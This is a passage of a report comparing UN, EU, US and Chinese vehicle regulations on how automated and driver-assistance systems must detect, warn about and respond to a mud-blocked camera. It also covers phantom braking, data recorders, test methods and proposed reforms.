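| 0 s | Warn with a visual signal and a sound or vibration | 0 m |
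| 4 s at the latest | Make the warning stronger and include vibration | 120 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin to stop, with hazard lights on | 300 m |
| 17.5 s | Reach a standstill | 413 m |

The car may slow down during the first ten seconds, and it should if a camera is muddy. The ten-second wait gives an inattentive driver time to take over, but it also lets a car with degraded sensing keep driving for several hundred metres. If the failure is severe, the car may begin to stop immediately (5.4.4.1.1). A single failed sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation (2.11.3).

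The car can also continue at a lower speed. The maker must declare a forward detection range of at least 150 metres for a top speed of 130 kilometres an hour, 90 metres for 100, and 60 metres for 80 (7.1.1). The system must lower its maximum speed when its actual range falls. If mud cuts the range from 150 metres to 60, 80 kilometres an hour is a reasonable new limit.

Whether the driver learns about the mud may depend on how the maker classifies it. If the maker treats a muddy camera as a failure, the system must show at least a visual signal (6.4.1). If the maker treats it as an environmental condition, slowing down can be enough, and the regulation does not require the system to explain why. The regulation's definitions support either reading. A single sensor failure is an example of a system failure (2.11.1), but fog, rain and sunlight are disturbances "without system faults" (Annex 4,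 2.15). Mud on a lens has features of both, which also makes it hard to classify under the ISO safety standards.

### Driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers level 2 systems. In the EU, it applies only to cars fitted with such a system, as the European Commission confirms in the recitals to a 2026 regulation.

Section 5.4 of Regulation 171 requires an active system to be able to detect sensor blockage, among other failures. The system must then safely end the affected assistance and inform the driver. The regulation doesn't specify how many seconds the system has to detect the blockage. It also doesn't require a safe stop just because a sensor is blocked, since the driver can continue without assistance.

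UNECE acknowledges the limits of this duty in the introduction, warning that the system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". It uses "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet and "shall aim to" for results that a system can't guarantee in every situation. These allowances are realistic for driver assistance, but they make it harder to prove that a system broke the rules by overlooking a film of dirt.

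The regulation is still changing. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the official Spanish version, includes the amendments in force since 26 September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a further draft from March 2026 that would change the provisions on system boundaries and on detecting when a driver stops paying attention.

### Vehicles without a driver

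The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles, so it can't rely on a driver to take over. Annex II requires the system to recognise the limits of its operational design domain (section 3) and to diagnose its own faults (section 4). If the system can't continue safely, it must bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash (section 5). The system must also report major failures to the occupants and any on-board or remote operator. The regulation sets no fixed time limit for recognising a dirty sensor.

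It also requires that, if a maker's safety plan includes a remote operator, the vehicle have cameras or similar equipment that show its interior and surroundings, so that the operator can assess the situation (Annex II, section 6). The operator may help but not drive. The rule doesn't require a separate display of sensor health or of the objects the software has detected. An operator looking through a muddy camera would have the required equipment but might not be able to assess the road.

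The narrower 2026 amendment took effect on 24 March and lifted the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a maker can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

UN Regulation 185 will cover automated driving systems more generally. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it in June 2026, and UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree.

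The regulation on automated driving systems relies on a different kind of evidence from Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a summary by one of the drafting group's chairs, who said that the regulation depends more on the maker's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict tests. Makers of very different vehicles can therefore choose suitable limits for a blocked camera, but two approved vehicles could tolerate different amounts of mud.

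The system's fallback is a "mitigated risk condition", usually a safe stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a British paper from September 2026, the reasons for this fallback include faults and leaving the operational design domain. A blocked sensor could lead to either.

### The United States

Paragraph S5.4 of FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused only by an obstructed sensor. When the system detects a malfunction, it must light a warning symbol for the driver. It doesn't have to slow or stop the car, since a person is driving. The standard sets no maximum time for detecting an obstruction.

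Carmakers objected mainly to another part of the standard, which requires cars to stop without touching the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour. They argued that cars would have to brake so early that other drivers might run into them. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the rules on warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but denied the petitioners' other requests. (The "obstructed" pedestrian in that test steps out from behind parked cars. The test doesn't involve a dirty sensor.)

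The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, then asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (January 2025) delayed the November changes. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the standard would apply and in what form. The deadline was still 1 September 2029.

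NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving systems. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, and one of the proposed chapters covers remote assistance. Until NHTSA makes a binding rule on the subject, federal law lets companies such as Waymo decide what their remote agents see.

### China

China's driver-assistance standard will affect many cars, since 70% of new passenger cars in 2026 have such functions, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) reports that the ministry announced the standard on 2 July. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) says the standard covers basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems, and systems that follow a navigation route. The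 standard also has rules on data recording, displays and controls, and user training.

Six months later, the standard for level 3 and 4 vehicles takes effect. AftermarketInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard* notes that it covers passenger and cargo vehicles but not automated parking. Authorities will assess a maker's safety case and run conformity tests, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). China's representative at the UN forum said the national rule builds on the UN's draft and adds more detailed provisions.

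The emergency-braking standard replaces a voluntary one from 2021, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. None of these published summaries describes a time limit, a required response or a test for a blocked sensor, so the comparison below omits China.

### The four answers compared

| Rule | Must it detect a blocked sensor? | How soon? | What must it do? | Whom must it tell? |
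|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 157 | Yes, through continuous self-checks (2.12, 5.1.6, 7.1.5) | No limit for detection; takeover request immediately afterwards (5.4.2) | Slow down, or hand over and stop if the driver doesn't respond (5.5, 7.1.5) | The driver, of a failure or handover (6.4.1) |
| UN 171 | Yes, if the blockage affects safe operation (5.4) | No fixed limit | End the affected assistance safely | The driver |
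| UN 185 (draft) | Indirectly, as a fault or a limit of the design domain | Mainly a matter for the maker's safety case | Fall back to a safe state if it can't continue | The user in a handover; the rules for remote staff are unsettled |
| EU 2022/1426 | Indirectly, as a fault or a limit of the design domain (Annex II, 3 and 4) | No fixed limit | Stop safely if it can't continue (Annex II, 5) | Occupants and any operator, of a major failure |
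| FMVSS 127 | Yes (S5.4) | Continuous checks, but no fixed limit | Light a warning symbol | The driver |

### Mud on the front camera

Suppose that mud covers part of a car's front camera, and the software reports an obstacle on an empty road. If the software also detects the mud, the rules have these effects:

| Vehicle | Compulsory warning | Compulsory safe stop | Must it disclose that the obstacle is false? |
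|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car under UN 157 | Yes, if the mud counts as a failure or the car hands over | Yes, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request | No |
| Level 2 car under UN 171 | Yes, if the mud affects safe operation | No | No |
| Driverless vehicle under EU 2022/1426 | Yes, if the mud causes a major failure | Yes, if it can't continue safely | No |
| Car with emergency braking under FMVSS 127 | Yes, if the mud reduces performance below the standard | No | No |

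A vehicle covered by UN Regulation 185 would also have to stop safely if it couldn't continue, but the warning would depend on whether it had a user who could take over.

Regulation 157 requires a view across the car's own lane and both neighbouring lanes, as far as the forward detection range (7.1). It sets no percentage for how much of a sensor may be blocked, so the effect of mud depends on where it is. Three lanes of 3.5 metres are 10.5 metres wide, which is about 6 degrees of the view at 100 metres. On a camera that covers 60 degrees, a patch over the middle tenth of the image could hide all three lanes at that distance, while a larger patch over the sky might hide nothing the car needs.

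If the software doesn't detect the mud, nothing triggers the specific duties to warn or stop. The car brakes for the phantom obstacle as it would for a real one. Under Regulation 157, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so the car must show the driver a visual signal (5.3.1.1 and 6.4.1). The signal indicates emergency braking but doesn't identify what the car has detected.

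The car's data recorder gives investigators little more. Under paragraphs 8.2 and 8.3, it must store the start and end of the emergency manoeuvre, the time to within a second, and the software version. It doesn't have to store the supposed obstacle, the camera image or the condition of the lens. Braking that is gentler than an emergency manoeuvre doesn't have to be recorded. A car that loses 15 miles an hour in two seconds, as in many of the Tesla complaints, brakes at about 3.4 metres per second squared, so the recorder wouldn't have to store the event.

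Requiring a car to tell the driver immediately about false obstacles would achieve little, because the car can't report an error that its software hasn't identified. It would be more practical to require the car to store what the software detected, so that an investigator could later compare the record with what was actually on the road. Regulation 157 requires makers to monitor incidents on the road and report critical ones to the authority, including "potential safety-relevant gaps" (Annex 4, 3.5.4). Repeated phantom braking could qualify, but the maker can report it only if it finds out about it.

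The regulation addresses the consequences of a false detection more directly than the detection itself. Under paragraph 7.1.8, a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce hazardous event", which is weaker wording than the "shall" used in most of the surrounding paragraphs. The manufacturer must describe how its design achieves this and demonstrate it to the testing body. One way to comply would be to have a second sensor check for the obstacle before the car brakes hard.

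### How authorities test for it

Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to document how the system copes with dust, water and ice (Annex 4, 3.4.4.2), but it has no standard test with mud on a camera. Testers may artificially cause errors on the track (Annex 5, 3.2.3). The authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit, but it doesn't check how the system reacts when several units fail at once (Annex 4, 4.1.2), such as when one splash covers two sensors.

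The compulsory test for needless braking uses harmless objects such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The car passes if it doesn't brake harder than 5 metres per second squared (Annex 5, 4.8). FMVSS 127 is stricter. In its tests, a car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared). Both sets of tests use clean sensors, so a car could pass and still brake needlessly when there is mud on a sensor.

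Regulation 157 requires at least five hours of testing on public roads in heavy traffic and, for faster systems, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. The system must be free of faults. A change in environmental conditions during the drive is recommended but not required (Annex 6).

Testers for Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, block a car's front radar by covering it with a piece of foam 20 centimetres square and 1 centimetre thick, of the kind used in dummy cars. The foam must fit closely against the car and block the radar consistently, so that the car's blockage detection doesn't reset during the test. If the car still detects a stationary dummy car, testers may double the foam's thickness.

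This method is easy to repeat, but it tests for total blockage. A partial covering of mud is harder to detect because the sensor still delivers data, some of it good. Testers could adapt the method to cameras by applying printed films with patches of known size and opacity, then measuring how long the car takes to warn the driver. Carmakers advertise Euro NCAP's ratings even though they are not law, so a published detection time could influence designs before any regulation sets a limit.

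### What safety groups and governments want to change

OICA, the international association of vehicle makers, welcomed Regulation 185 in March 2026. Motoring organisations were more cautious. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the new rules a beginning that will need refinement.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have asked for changes to the handover. They want warnings to get stronger if the person in the car doesn't re-engage as expected, and the system to keep safe control until the handover is complete. They also want the vehicle to go to its safe state instead of handing over if the time runs out or was too short from the start. These changes would matter when mud suddenly covers a sensor, which gives less notice than the planned end of a motorway.

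Another British paper compares the regulation's requirements with its instructions for assessing them. It found requirements with no matching assessment, and the reverse. The UN forum has so far responded with further work. In November it received a guidance document that covers failure situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a new working group planned to meet in The Hague in December to begin a second phase.

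Japan has asked the group to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan is concerned that the reasons for such a model's decisions are hard to see, which complicates accident investigations. The model may also have no list of detected obstacles to store.

Remote support is also on the agenda. Britain proposes to start by agreeing on definitions that separate remote driving from remote assistance, without adding new requirements. New rules might follow on what a vehicle must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Remote assistance would also be considered further under the proposal, which could include whether an agent must be told that the camera is dirty.
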